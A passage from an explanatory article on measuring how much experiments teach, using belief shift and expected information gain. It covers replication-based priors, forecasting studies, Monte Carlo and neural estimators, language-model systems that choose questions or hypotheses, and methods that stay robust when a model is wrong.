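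where the changes ignore direction and the probabilities on the right are the reader's own before she sees the result. If she thinks a study is more likely than not to reach significance, she will learn more if it doesn't. This is why a negative result on the investigator's test, which she considers less likely, moves her belief by more percentage points than a positive one.

Abadie uses replications of 18 laboratory experiments in economics to estimate how likely a reader might reasonably expect a significant result to be. With 120 participants, the median size of the original experiments, the probability is 56%, which makes a non-significant result 29% more informative than a significant one. The difference can be much larger in bigger studies. In one of his examples, a study with 10,000 observations has a 99% chance of reaching significance, so a reader learns almost nothing from a significant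 result and about a hundred times as much from a non-significant one.

Abadie measures changes in probability rather than bits, and KL divergence can rank results differently. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 10% probability, and a test will either rule it out (with probability 60%) or raise it to 25%. Ruling it out changes the probability by 10 percentage points and is worth 0.15 bits, while the other result changes it by 15 points but is worth only 0.13 bits. In Abadie's economics example, however, using KL divergence strengthens his case, with about 0.59 bits for non-significance and 0.34 for significance.

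His argument assumes the reader has no particular reason to think the effect is exactly zero. He thinks this is normal in economics but not in, say, research on extrasensory perception. He also warns that his replications came from published studies, which probably makes significance look more likely than it is. A reader who sees the estimate and its standard error learns nothing more from being told whether the estimate is significant.

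A weak study is still uninformative. If a study has only a 20% chance of reaching significance, failing to reach it is a quarter as informative as reaching it. *Two Kinds of Nothing* (2026) argues that finance papers constantly report finding no evidence of an effect, but that researchers rarely check how informative those findings are. One check is an equivalence test, which determines whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

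### Planning for a surprise

Mikhaeil and Green also want to help funders choose between future studies. They distinguish a consensus prior, which is what the field believes, from a pioneer prior, held by an expert who has reasons to think the field is wrong. The expert forecasts the data from her own prior and works out how far those data would shift everyone else's beliefs, much as in Gross and Bergstrom's public value.

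In one example, the consensus prior for an effect has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A pioneer suspects that earlier studies were biased, and her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. Suppose she proposes a study with a standard error of 1, and her colleagues will use its result to update the consensus prior. She expects the result to shift their estimate by about 2.2 (root mean square), while they expect a shift of only about 0.7.

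A funder has to decide how far to trust the pioneer. Mikhaeil and Green suggest mixing the pioneer's prior, with weight w, and the consensus prior, with weight 1 − w. The funder forecasts the data from this mixture and averages the resulting distances. Gross and Bergstrom's model does not account for such trust.

But they use two different priors in the same calculation. They measure the distance from the consensus prior, but calculate the field's final beliefs by updating the funder's mixture. If the funder trusts the pioneer completely, a study that collects no data at all scores 3.6, the distance between the consensus prior and the pioneer's. This helps explain why they find that even a small pilot study can be expected to teach a lot. Much of that learning would come from accepting the pioneer's argument, which the field could do without paying for a study. Updating the consensus prior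 on the forecast data, as in the example above, avoids the problem.

### Where can the priors come from?

Knuteson got his historical priors from books and from people who remembered the discoveries, decades after the results were known. Mikhaeil and Green suggest better sources for new work: a meta-analysis of earlier studies, a prediction market among experts, or a survey that pays people for accurate answers.

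*A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* examines 16 collections of results from different fields and concludes that most significant findings seem to be in the right direction. But some of the collections show clear signs that researchers were selective in what they analysed and reported. If published effects are too large, a prior based on a meta-analysis of them will be too high, and an unbiased replication will seem more informative than it is.

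In *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026) recommend thinking about how an effect might vary between people before guessing its average. For example, if a treatment helps one person in five by 10 points and does nothing for the rest, the average effect is only 2 points.

Researchers can also ask people to predict a result before anyone knows it. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, found 104 papers that had done this, with over 3,000 predicted outcomes. In one of them, Cohn and colleagues handed "lost" wallets to strangers around the world and counted how many the strangers returned:

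| | No money | $13 | $94 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists' average forecast | 69% | 69% | 66% |
| Wallets returned | 39% | 57% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate accurately for the wallets with the most money but very poorly for the empty ones. They also failed to predict the main finding, that people returned more wallets when there was more money inside.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022)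 found that behavioural scientists never consistently beat simple models and that they overestimated how well interventions work.

Pooling forecasts seems to make them much more accurate. According to *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, 65% of individual experts could tell which of two policies would have the larger effect, but the average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time. The Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected DellaVigna and Vivalt's forecasts, advises researchers to pool forecasts even when they have only a few, shrink them towards realistic values and give more weight to forecasters with good track records.

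A funder who wants an accurate forecast of how much a study will teach should shrink the experts' predictions to correct for their optimism. But someone measuring how much the experts learned from a finished study needs their actual beliefs as the prior, however optimistic.

An average forecast isn't a complete prior, because it doesn't show how uncertain people were. The return rate for empty wallets was 30 points below the economists' forecast. If the study was precise and their prior was normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, the shift in their best guess was worth 6.5 bits. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it was worth 1.6 bits. Asking people how sure they are may not solve this problem, because confidence tracked accuracy poorly.

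Evans and colleagues suggest a rougher measure that avoids this difficulty. They test whether a result differs significantly from the average forecast instead of from zero. In their collection of social science results, more differed significantly from the average forecast than from zero.

### Importance, quality and credibility

Neither Knuteson's scores nor Mikhaeil and Green's reflect how important a question is. Dividing by cost doesn't help, because a cheap answer to a trivial question can still score well.

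The scores also use each study's standard error without adjustment, though it reflects only chance variation, not flaws in the design. Suppose an observational study of citizenship had reported the same estimate and standard error as the New York trial. A reader who thought selection bias could easily have shifted the estimate by 0.3 in either direction should allow for this in the likelihood. With the normal prior, the distance then falls from 0.27 to 0.13.

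Knuteson ignores the possibility of a mistake in the experiment. This omission matters most for the results that score highest on his measure. In 2011, physicists in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN had arrived slightly faster than light. If the field had given this a probability of one in a million, the finding would have been worth 6 units at face value, twice as much as the tau lepton. But if there was a 1% chance that an experimental mistake would produce such a reading, the probability that neutrinos travel faster than light rises only to about one in 10,000, and the finding is worth less than 0.0002 units. The following year, the team traced the anomaly mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable.

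## How is the expected shift computed, and can a machine pursue it?

Knuteson could score the Tevatron's search for the Higgs boson by hand because he gave it only two outcomes. A telescope or a blood survey has a huge number of possible readings, each of which would lead to a different posterior.

As before, Bayes' rule lets her avoid working out those posteriors by averaging, over states and outcomes,

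log₂ [p(y | x) / p(y)]

but the difficulty only moves. The numerator comes straight from her model of the experiment. The denominator is the likelihood of y averaged over every state she considers possible, and each y needs its own average. As Huan and colleagues point out, that average may also change with each design she wants to compare. For a true-or-false hypothesis it has two terms. For an engineer whose simulation has a hundred unknown inputs and takes an hour to run, an exact answer is out of reach.

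### Nested Monte Carlo

The standard method replaces both averages with random draws:

1. Draw a state x from the prior.
2. Simulate an outcome y for that state.
3. Work out the likelihood of y in that state, p(y | x).
4. Draw M fresh states from the prior and average the likelihood of the same y over them. This estimates p(y).
5. Subtract the logarithm of the average from the logarithm of p(y | x).
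6. Repeat the whole procedure N times and average the answers.

If M is small, the result is too high on average. Step 4 estimates p(y) correctly on average, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average, because the logarithm curve bends downwards. Suppose p(y) is 0.5 and two estimates of it are 0.4 and 0.6. Their base-2 logarithms average −1.03, while the logarithm of 0.5 is −1. Step 5 subtracts the logarithm, so an error that makes it too low makes the result too high. With one fresh state per pass, the method would give an average of 0.504 bits for the investigator's usual test, more than twice the true value of 0.236. With ten, it would give 0.260.

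*Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) reports that the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/M and the variance in proportion to 1/N. To halve her typical error, the investigator therefore has to double M and quadruple N, which takes eight times the computing, compared with four times for an ordinary Monte Carlo average. Reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times the computing.

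### Getting more from each simulation

*Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* reduces the computation engineers need to choose from a short list of designs. The method uses one set of states for both loops, but leaves the state that produced an outcome out of that outcome's average. The likelihood is usually high at that state, so including it would raise the average and lower the estimate of the expected shift. Simulating measurement noise takes little computation, so the method generates 100 noisy outcomes from each run of the slow model. All the designs share the same states, so an unlucky draw affects them all alike. The algorithm then drops designs that are almost certainly not the best and uses the remaining computation on the others.

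One test compared ten designs for learning about 100 unknown quantities, and the best two were worth 12.2 and 11.7 bits. The improved estimator picked the best design in all of 1,000 trials with about a hundredth of the model runs that plain nested Monte Carlo needed, even before the algorithm began dropping designs.

The estimates are still too high, but in most settings the bias helps in choosing a design, because it tends to be larger for more informative designs and so exaggerates the gaps between them. An engineer who only wants the best design can use these estimates, but she shouldn't quote them as the experiment's value.

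### Learned bounds

Nested Monte Carlo is also wasteful because it estimates p(y) from scratch for every outcome, even when two outcomes are nearly identical. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019) describes an alternative, which is to train a neural network that takes any outcome and returns an approximate posterior q(x | y). The average of

log₂ [q(x | y) / p(x)]

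can never exceed the expected information gain, however poor the network is. *TestBED* (2026), a software toolkit for designing experiments, traces this bound to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov.

The average is the improvement in score that the investigator would expect if she announced the network's forecast after each result. It is a lower bound because the logarithmic score is proper, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the exact posterior. Suppose a crude network forecasts 80% after a positive result and 50% after a negative one. The bound is then 0.182 bits. If training changes these forecasts to 90% and 40%, the bound rises to 0.235, just short of the true value of 0.236. Training consists of raising the bound, and the same procedure can adjust the design at the same time.

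Another lower bound needs only a small change to nested Monte Carlo. If the investigator includes the state that produced the outcome among the states in step 4, the estimate is too low on average instead of too high. Hedman (2026), in *MD-BED*, sets out the two versions side by side. For the investigator's test they give:

| Fresh states per pass | Lower bound (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
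| 1 | 0.117 | 0.504 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 0.260 |
| 100 | 0.234 | 0.238 |

With both bounds, she can tell how accurate her estimate is without knowing the true value. However, with 1,000 fresh states the lower bound can't exceed about 10 bits, because the likelihood in the true state can be at most L + 1 times its average over that state and L fresh ones.

*Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) avoids the inner loop. When the state and the noise are normally distributed and the outcome depends linearly on the state, the expected information gain depends only on the ratio of the outcome's total variance to its noise variance. The astronomer's readings have a variance of 8, of which 4 is noise, so one measurement is worth ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit. Doumbouya and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form for more general models. The bounds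 are exact in the linear normal case and loosen as the model departs from it.

### One step or a whole series

Most investigators run several experiments and can use the result of each to choose the next. The simplest approach is to run whichever experiment has the highest expected gain now, update, and choose again. This can miss steps that become useful only later. In the blinded drug trial described earlier, neither the result for groups A and B nor the key to the labels is worth anything alone, but together they are worth 1 bit. If the alternative is a weak test worth 0.1 bits, an analyst who looks only one step ahead will run it, probably twice, and learn at most 0.2 bits.

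Planning the whole series is much harder, since ten possible experiments with ten outcomes each allow ten billion series of five. The usual remedy is a design policy, a neural network that takes the results so far and returns the next experiment. Adam Foster and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Deep Adaptive Design, in 2021. During training, the computer draws a state from the prior, uses the network to choose each experiment in a simulated series, and scores the whole series with the lower bound in the table. Expected gains add up along a series by the chain rule, so the score for an early experiment includes the later gains it makes possible.

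The network's input includes the results but not the state. As Hedman notes, the probabilities of its choices therefore cancel from the ratio inside the logarithm, and the score can be computed from the likelihoods of the outcomes alone. Nearly all the computing happens before the first real experiment, after which, according to *Action-BED* (2026), an investigator can use the policy almost instantly.

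Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, apply the idea to finding which of many factors affect a product. Testing every combination of 12 factors at two levels each would take 4,096 runs. In simulations, their policy matched or beat the strongest fixed plan, and it gained most when there were few runs relative to the number of factors. They had to add a penalty during training to stop the network from repeatedly choosing the same settings. They say that repeating a design gives no additional information. That is too strong when results are noisy, since a second run of the investigator's test is worth 0.162 bits, but a policy that ignores its own results has clearly failed.

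Several laboratories working on one question can also waste effort by repeating each other's work. If two of them run the investigator's test, each expects 0.236 bits, but their pooled data are worth only 0.398 bits. The missing 0.074 bits is the information that one laboratory's result gives about the other's. Hedman proves that this equality holds for any two laboratories whose results are independent once the state is known. His solution is to train all the policies together on the value of the pooled data, though each laboratory later acts only on its own results.

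All these methods take the prior and the likelihood as given, although Abdulsamad and colleagues look for designs that hold up when the model is wrong.

### Teaching a language model to ask questions

A language model can also play the investigator. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to play Twenty Questions, rewarding each question by its expected information gain over a fixed list of 200 animals. A larger model, GPT-5, supplied the likelihoods by estimating the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each animal.

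They also tried rewarding the information each question actually produced, which was the logarithm of the answer's probability given the right animal divided by its predictive probability. In the investigator's test, a positive result would earn a reward of 0.37 bits if the hypothesis is true and −1.63 bits if it is false. The reward averages 0.236 bits, but any single reward mostly reflects luck. Rewarding the average directly removes that noise, and led to better play on animals, plants and countries, though not on celebrities.

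The trained model identified more targets than the untrained one in all four categories. The trained model took 39 seconds a game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM, a method that estimates information gain during play from the language model's own guesses.

Kriz and colleagues trained another version on medical Twenty Questions in three specialties, then had it question simulated patients. On 92 cases from other specialties, GPT-5 reached the right answer 90.2% of the time from the trained model's transcripts, compared with 84.8% from the untrained model's. The difference is only five cases, which could be due to chance.

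Looking further ahead helped greatly in a task designed to require it, where the model first had to ask for context that was uninformative by itself. It helped much less in ordinary Twenty Questions.

### AutoDiscovery

In Twenty Questions, the possible answers are known from the start. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a dataset but no question. Their system, AutoDiscovery, looks for results that shift the model's beliefs. It proposes a hypothesis about the data, writes and runs code to test it, and uses the result to decide what to look at next.

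To measure the model's prior belief, the system asks it many times whether the hypothesis is true and counts the answers. It then adds the test result to the prompt and asks again. The counts define two Beta distributions, which are standard curves for an unknown proportion:

prior: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

where n is the number of times it asks in each round, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of "true" answers before and after the result. The belief shift is the KL divergence of the second curve from the first.

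Suppose the system asks the model ten times before the test and ten times after it. If the model answers "true" seven times before and twice after, the average belief falls from 67% to 45%, a shift of 1.81 bits. If it answers "true" seven times both before and after, the shift is still 0.12 bits, because the method treats the repeated answers as new evidence. The size of the shift therefore depends partly on how often the system asks. It isn't comparable with the investigator's 0.174 or 0.337 bits, which measure a change in the probability of the hypothesis itself.

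AutoDiscovery avoids the problem of repeated answers by counting a result as a surprise only if the average belief crosses 50%. The reward is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise, so the size of the divergence does not affect the direction of the search.

The system searches for hypotheses using Monte Carlo tree search, a method common in game-playing programs. It builds a tree in which each hypothesis builds on earlier ones. To choose which branch to extend, it takes the share of each branch's hypotheses that produced a surprise, adds a bonus that is larger for rarely visited branches, and picks the branch with the highest total. The language model then proposes a new hypothesis based on the results along that branch, and the system uses the outcome to update the scores of every hypothesis above it.

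Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, allowing it 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods, including a tree search that always followed the most successful branch. It did best on 17 of the 21 datasets.

They also asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in science and engineering to judge 1,620 hypotheses that had surprised the model, pooled from searches guided by four different rewards. The judges were also surprised by 67% of the hypotheses found with AutoDiscovery's own reward, compared with 11% when the search pursued hypotheses the model simply called surprising, 15% when it pursued those the model called interesting, and 21% when it pursued those the model called useful. But the judges found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever reward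 had guided the search.

Unlike the divergence, the reward can also favour the worse of two tests. If the investigator scored her own tests by whether they moved her across 50%, her usual test would have a 38% chance of doing so. An error-free test would have only a 30% chance, because it would reverse her opinion only if her hypothesis was false. Favouring the worse test breaks Ginebra's minimum requirement for a measure of information.

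### Rewarding the shift that happened

Lindley's measure is an average that the investigator calculates before the experiment. AutoDiscovery runs the experiment first and then returns to the areas where beliefs have changed most often. Calculating the expected shift in advance would be difficult, because a hypothesis written as an English sentence doesn't come with the likelihood that the calculation requires. The approach is practical because testing a hypothesis on existing data takes little effort. It wouldn't suit an astronomer deciding what to observe, because she can't make 500 observations just to find out which ones surprise her.

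If the model's beliefs were well calibrated, average realised shifts would match the expected ones. Rewarding realised shifts differs most from maximising expected shifts when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to a false claim. The expected shift from even an error-free test of the claim is only 0.08 bits, so a system that maximised the expected shift would probably never run the test. If the test were run, the realised shift would be 6.6 bits, and a system that rewards realised shifts would go on to explore related claims. Such a system can therefore find false beliefs that the model holds with confidence.

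But it also rewards mistakes. A bug in the code can reverse a belief as easily as a discovery can, and among 500 tests of one dataset, some will give striking results by chance. Agarwal and colleagues had two people check 175 of the experiments on one dataset, and about 98% were valid and correctly coded. This suggests that bugs were rare, but it doesn't show how many results were due to chance.

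### Surprised by the same thing twice

AutoDiscovery also doesn't carry its updated beliefs from one experiment to the next. It scores every hypothesis against the language model's initial beliefs, even if an earlier finding has made the result predictable. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, identify this as a fault. The same double counting occurs when two laboratories each claim 0.236 bits for data that are worth 0.398 bits together.

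Experts in neuroscience and social science saw some of the system's hypotheses, along with the five most similar earlier findings. The experts changed their prior beliefs about half the time. They judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that had surprised the model, and 8 of the 32 in social science.

The remedy is to put the 25 most similar earlier findings in the prompt before asking the model for its prior belief. The follow-up also simplifies the measure, counting a surprise when the average belief moves by at least 30 percentage points. In runs of 200 hypotheses, the new priors reduced the number of surprises from 85 to 53 on average, a net fall of about 37%. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but some new ones arose. Showing the model every earlier finding worked slightly less well and, in longer runs, used over eight times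 as much text.

Agarwal and colleagues call the missing 37% spurious. That figure may be somewhat too high, judging by the experts' figures of 30% and 25%, although each expert saw only five earlier findings.

Correcting the reward alone did not change how many real surprises the search found. The system kept proposing the same sort of hypothesis and simply scored it lower. The revised system therefore picks the next hypothesis from the model's suggestions differently. It skips a suggestion if earlier findings have already moved its prior by more than 20 points, discards near-duplicates, and favors whatever least resembles its past work.

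With 500 hypotheses on each of five datasets, these changes raised the number of surprises by 30.6%, or about 41 per run, when surprises were counted with the updated priors. About half of the gain seems to come from discarding duplicates. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the system may now skip claims whose conflicting evidence warrants a second look.

### Choosing experiments with explicit models

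*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. The model proposes equations that might describe a system. Conventional statistical software then fits each equation's unknown constants, calculates how probable each equation is given the data, and chooses the next experiment. The software also shows the language model which equations are doing well and where their predictions fail, and the model proposes new ones. Each hypothesis is an equation with a specified error distribution and therefore has a likelihood, so the software can estimate an experiment's expected information gain before anyone runs it.

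The unknown state has two parts, the correct type of equation M (which they call the model family) and its constants Θ. The chain rule divides the expected gain between them:

I(Y; M, Θ) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; Θ | M)

The first term on the right is the expected information from the outcome about which equation is correct. The second is the expected information about the constants if the scientist already knew the equation, averaged over the equations and weighted by their probabilities.

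Suppose a scientist has two equally plausible equations. Each has one constant that is equally likely to be low or high, and the instrument makes no errors. At one setting, both equations predict a reading of 10 if the constant is low and 20 if it is high, so an experiment there gives 1 bit about the constant and nothing about the equation. At a second setting, one equation predicts 10 and the other 20 whatever the constant is, so the experiment gives 1 bit about the equation alone. At a third setting, all four combinations of equation and constant predict different readings, so the experiment gives 2 bits, one about the equation and one about the constant. A scientist who counted only information about the equation would value the second and third settings equally.

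Yuh and colleagues tested the system on four sets of simulated problems, covering enzyme reactions, ecological and statistical processes, forces and motion, and altered laws of physics. On all four, its final prediction error was lower than that of other language-model systems and of a language model predicting directly from the data. All the systems compared used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5.

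A separate test measured what the statistical software contributes. Each method received the same 20 randomly chosen observations and the same 12 equations, including the right one. The error was 4.7 times smaller when the software chose and fitted the equation than when the language model made predictions directly. The software picked the right equation in 184 of 217 cases, and the language model in 172. The software did much better on the ecological and force problems (42 of 57 against 20) but worse on the other two sets (142 of 160 against 152).

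The observations in that test were random, so it shows nothing about the choice of experiments. An earlier set of runs addresses that question. The table gives the final prediction error as a multiple of the error when the software maximised the joint information gain:

| What the software maximised | Enzymes | Ecology and statistics | Forces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information about equation and constants | 1 | 1 | 1 |
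| Information about the equation only | 1.3 | 1.1 | 93 |
| Information about the constants only | 1.1 | 1.7 | 41 |
| Nothing (random experiments) | 2.0 | 5.6 | 409 |

Choosing experiments by any kind of information beat choosing them at random. The joint measure beat the better of its two parts by only about 10% on the first two sets. The ratios for forces are huge, but the errors being compared were all tiny. In a later comparison, the other methods nearly caught up on the force problems by the end, and the joint measure's main benefit there was that it reached a low error after fewer experiments.

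## What if the investigator's beliefs or model are wrong?

A computer that searches for the most informative experiment uses a prior and likelihood supplied by whoever set up the problem, and either can be wrong. The prior alone can greatly change the expected information gain. For the usual test, which is right four times in five, the expected gain is 0.278 bits for someone who gives the hypothesis a 50% chance and 0.012 bits for someone who gives it 99%. It is zero for someone who is certain, even if she is wrong.

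If the hypothesis is false, one run of the test would improve the forecast of the state made by the person at 99% by 1.17 bits on average. She expects only about a hundredth of that, so she has little reason to run it. The person who is certain can't learn from any result, because she gives "false" a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays zero whatever the likelihood.

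The shape of a prior also affects the expected gain. Cook's *How much do you expect to learn from that experiment?* compares a normal and a Cauchy prior for an unknown number, each with half its probability between −1 and 1. The normal prior puts 5% of its probability beyond ±2.9, while the Cauchy, which has heavier tails, puts 5% beyond ±12.7. A measurement with a standard error of 1 has an expected gain of 0.58 nats (0.84 bits) with the normal prior and 1.20 nats (1.73 bits) with the Cauchy. Choosing the Cauchy therefore roughly doubles the value of the experiment, though few people could say which prior better describes their beliefs about extreme values.

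### Moving without learning

A wrong likelihood does more damage. Suppose the investigator gives her hypothesis 70% and trusts her test to be right 80% of the time, but the apparatus is broken and its result is really a coin toss. She updates as usual:

| Result | Probability she gives it | Real probability | Belief shift (bits) | Change in her accuracy if the hypothesis is true (bits) | Change if it is false (bits) |
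| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.174 | +0.368 | −1.632 |
| Negative | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.337 | −0.926 | +1.074 |
| Real average | | | 0.256 | −0.279 | −0.279 |

Accuracy here is the logarithmic score, so a positive number means she gives the truth a higher probability than before. Her beliefs shift slightly more than the 0.236 bits she expected, but her forecast becomes worse by 0.279 bits on average, whichever answer is true.

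Repeating the test makes things worse. After 100 coin tosses, there is a 76% chance that she is more than 99% sure of an answer, and that answer is equally likely to be "true" or "false", regardless of which is correct.

The belief shift measures how far the investigator's beliefs moved, but it measures learning only if her model is right. Good's theorem and the guarantee that evidence improves a forecast on average also hold only relative to her own beliefs. A small error in the model does less harm. If the test is really right 70% of the time, and her 70% prior is sound, she still gains 0.064 bits on average. Her average gain falls to zero when the test is right about 66% of the time.

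### Hypotheses nobody listed

The 100 coin tosses will probably produce between 40 and 60 positive results. Under her model, the chance of that is below one in 100,000 whether the hypothesis is true or false. But Bayes' rule only compares the two states she has listed, so she keeps updating even though both fit the data badly.

She could have listed a third possibility, that the test is worthless. If she gives this a probability of 10%, the information she expects to gain about the hypothesis from one run falls from 0.236 to 0.188 bits. After 50 positives in 100 runs, she becomes almost certain that the test is worthless, and her probability for the hypothesis goes back to 70%.

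However, no investigator can list every possible hypothesis. The expected information gain is the average amount she would learn in worlds drawn at random from her model, and when the truth is missing from her list, the real world isn't one of them. More data then usually pushes her towards whichever listed hypothesis makes the least bad predictions, and she can become very sure of it.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, point out that an investigator uses her model both to choose an experiment and to interpret its result. Her choice of experiment can hide errors in her interpretation. Suppose she believes that a quantity changes in a straight line as she turns a dial from −1 to 1, and she wants to learn the line's slope and height. Her uncertainty about the reading is always greatest at one end of the dial, so the most informative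 measurement is always there. If her prior variances for slope and height and the noise variance are all 1, a first measurement is worth 0.79 bits at an end and 0.5 bits in the middle.

Suppose the true relation is a curve that equals 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. Her measurements at the ends fit a flat line at 1 perfectly. She never measures the middle, where her prediction is badly wrong, because her model gives her no reason to look there.

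In a simulation by Barlas and colleagues, the task is to find two hidden objects on a plane by measuring the strength of their signals at chosen points. The standard method soon measures close to both objects when the model is right, but when some readings are corrupted and the model doesn't account for this, the method explores poorly and fails to locate both.

### Planning against an opponent

Abdulsamad and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of experiment as a game. The experimenter chooses a design or a random mixture of designs. An imaginary opponent, "nature", then changes her joint distribution of state and outcome to minimize what the experiment teaches her. Without a limit on this change, nature would make the outcome independent of the state, and every experiment would be worthless. The rules therefore cap the average KL divergence of nature's distribution from the experimenter's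 model.

The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1, where a larger budget means a smaller α. It replaces mutual information with a quantity called Sibson's α-mutual information:

α/(α − 1) × log₂ Σ_y [Σ_x P(x) p(y | x)^α]^(1/α)

It also changes how she should update:

Q(x) ∝ P(x) × p(y | x)^α

As α approaches 1, both formulas return to the usual ones. At α = 0.5, a positive result on her test doubles her odds where it used to multiply them by four, so she moves from 70% to 82.4%. The value of the test falls from 0.236 to 0.127 bits. The table shows the average change in her accuracy under each way of updating:

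| | Usual update (bits) | Update with α = 0.5 (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test is right 80% of the time | +0.236 | +0.182 |
| The test is a coin toss | −0.279 | −0.072 |

The cautious update is the better of the two if the chance of a coin toss is above about one in five. If she can put a number on that chance, though, she would do better to include it in her likelihood and keep the cautious update for doubts she can't spell out.

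Abdulsamad and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments on each of two problems. In the first, the experimenter fits a straight line and assumes normal errors, but the real errors include more extreme values. In the second, she compares success rates in two groups, and the real counts vary more than she assumes. The experiments seemed more informative by the standard measure, but Abdulsamad and colleagues call that comparison "self-referential" because the measure is calculated as if the model were true. The standard posteriors were badly overconfident, with stated ranges that contained the true value much less often than they should have. Lower values of α corrected the overconfidence.

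The errors in the final estimates also fell, much more for the two groups than for the straight line. With the best design for each α, the typical error for the straight line fell from 0.257 at α = 1 to 0.247 at α = 0.056. For the two groups, it fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α = 0.115. Much of the improvement for the two groups came from the cautious update rather than the choice of design, since randomly chosen designs with α = 0.237 had an error of 0.090, already lower than that of the best standard design.

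With 100 participants to divide between the two groups, the robust measure puts all of them in one group when α is about 0.15 or lower. Except at the lowest α that Abdulsamad and colleagues tried (0.011), this gives a smaller average error than the standard split of 41 to 59, but it leaves no way to compare the groups directly. They accept that planning for the worst case can be too conservative. The experimenter also has to choose α before she has data, and they leave open how to adjust it as data arrive.

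The budget doesn't guard against one kind of error. If the experimenter's model says that something is impossible, no model within the budget can make it possible, because the KL divergence would be infinite. The alternative test, which misses half the true cases but supposedly never comes out positive when the hypothesis is false, is worth 0.234 bits by the usual measure, just below her usual test. By the robust measure at α = 0.5, it is worth 0.189 bits, well above the usual test's 0.127. The robust measure ranks it higher because it keeps the false-positive rate at zero, even though that rate comes from a model she suspects is wrong.

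### Giving less weight to suspicious data

Barlas and colleagues replace the likelihood itself. They update beliefs by

Q(x) ∝ P(x) × exp(−ω × loss(x, y))

where the loss measures how badly state x accounts for outcome y, and ω sets how strongly the data count. If the loss is the surprisal of the outcome in nats and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. They mostly use a loss that gives less weight to readings far from what the investigator predicted. With one suggested setting, a reading three standard deviations from the prediction has a weight of 0.32 of the maximum.

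Their measure of an experiment's value, the Gibbs expected information gain, uses the same loss to weight each possible outcome when planning. An outcome that looks like contamination therefore has little influence on the choice of experiment. In the search for hidden objects, this method found both objects despite the corrupted readings. Across their tests, it roughly matched the standard method when the model was right and tended to beat it when the model was wrong.

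The drawback is that a real discovery can look just like contamination. Discounting extreme readings would have protected physicists from the mistaken report of faster-than-light neutrinos, but it would also slow them down if the next anomaly were real. The investigator must also choose ω before she has any data, and few methods exist for doing that.

### Was the shift larger than the model allows?

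Another approach is to keep the standard method and check for signs that the beliefs or model are wrong. DeGroot suggested comparing the observed belief shift with the distribution of shifts that the investigator expected. The astronomer's guess for a planet's mass was 10 Earth masses, with a standard deviation of 2, and her instrument's error had the same standard deviation. Before one measurement, she expects the shift to be distributed as 0.139 + 0.361z² bits, where z has a standard normal distribution. A reading of 16 shifts her belief by 1.76 bits, and the probability of a shift at least that large is 3.4% under her model. A reading of 22 shifts it by 6.6 bits, and if her model is right, a shift at least that large should happen about once in 45,000 measurements.

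Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, turn this into a formal check. They calculate the probability, under the predictive distribution, of a shift at least as large as the observed one:

p = P(D(Y) ≥ D(y observed))

They show that with plenty of data, p approaches the probability that a value drawn at random from the prior is at least as unlikely under the prior as the true value. If the planet's true mass is 16 Earth masses, three standard deviations from the astronomer's guess, p approaches about 0.003.

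Nott and colleagues designed the check to detect a prior that puts its probability in the wrong place. They distinguish this from a wrong likelihood, where no value of the unknown fits the data well. The check can miss a wrong likelihood because it depends on the data only through the posterior. It can also fail when the data have too little detail. The investigator's test has only two results, and she gives the more surprising one a probability of 38%, so no single run could make her suspicious.

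*Quantifying Concordance in Cosmology* (Seehars, Grandis and colleagues, 2015) defines "Surprise" as the observed KL divergence minus the expected one, and applies it to data from WMAP and Planck, two satellites that mapped the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Moving from WMAP's final results to Planck's 2013 results shifted beliefs about the standard cosmological model by about 27 bits, compared with about 10 expected from the WMAP results. The Surprise was 17.6 bits, and a deviation that large would have a probability of only 0.2% if the two data sets were consistent.

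The check couldn't show whether the theory or one of the data sets was wrong, but Planck's 2015 results helped to answer that. They differed sharply from Planck's 2013 results, with a Surprise of 56.3 bits, but agreed with WMAP slightly better than expected (−5.1 bits). This points to a problem in the 2013 data or their analysis rather than in the theory.

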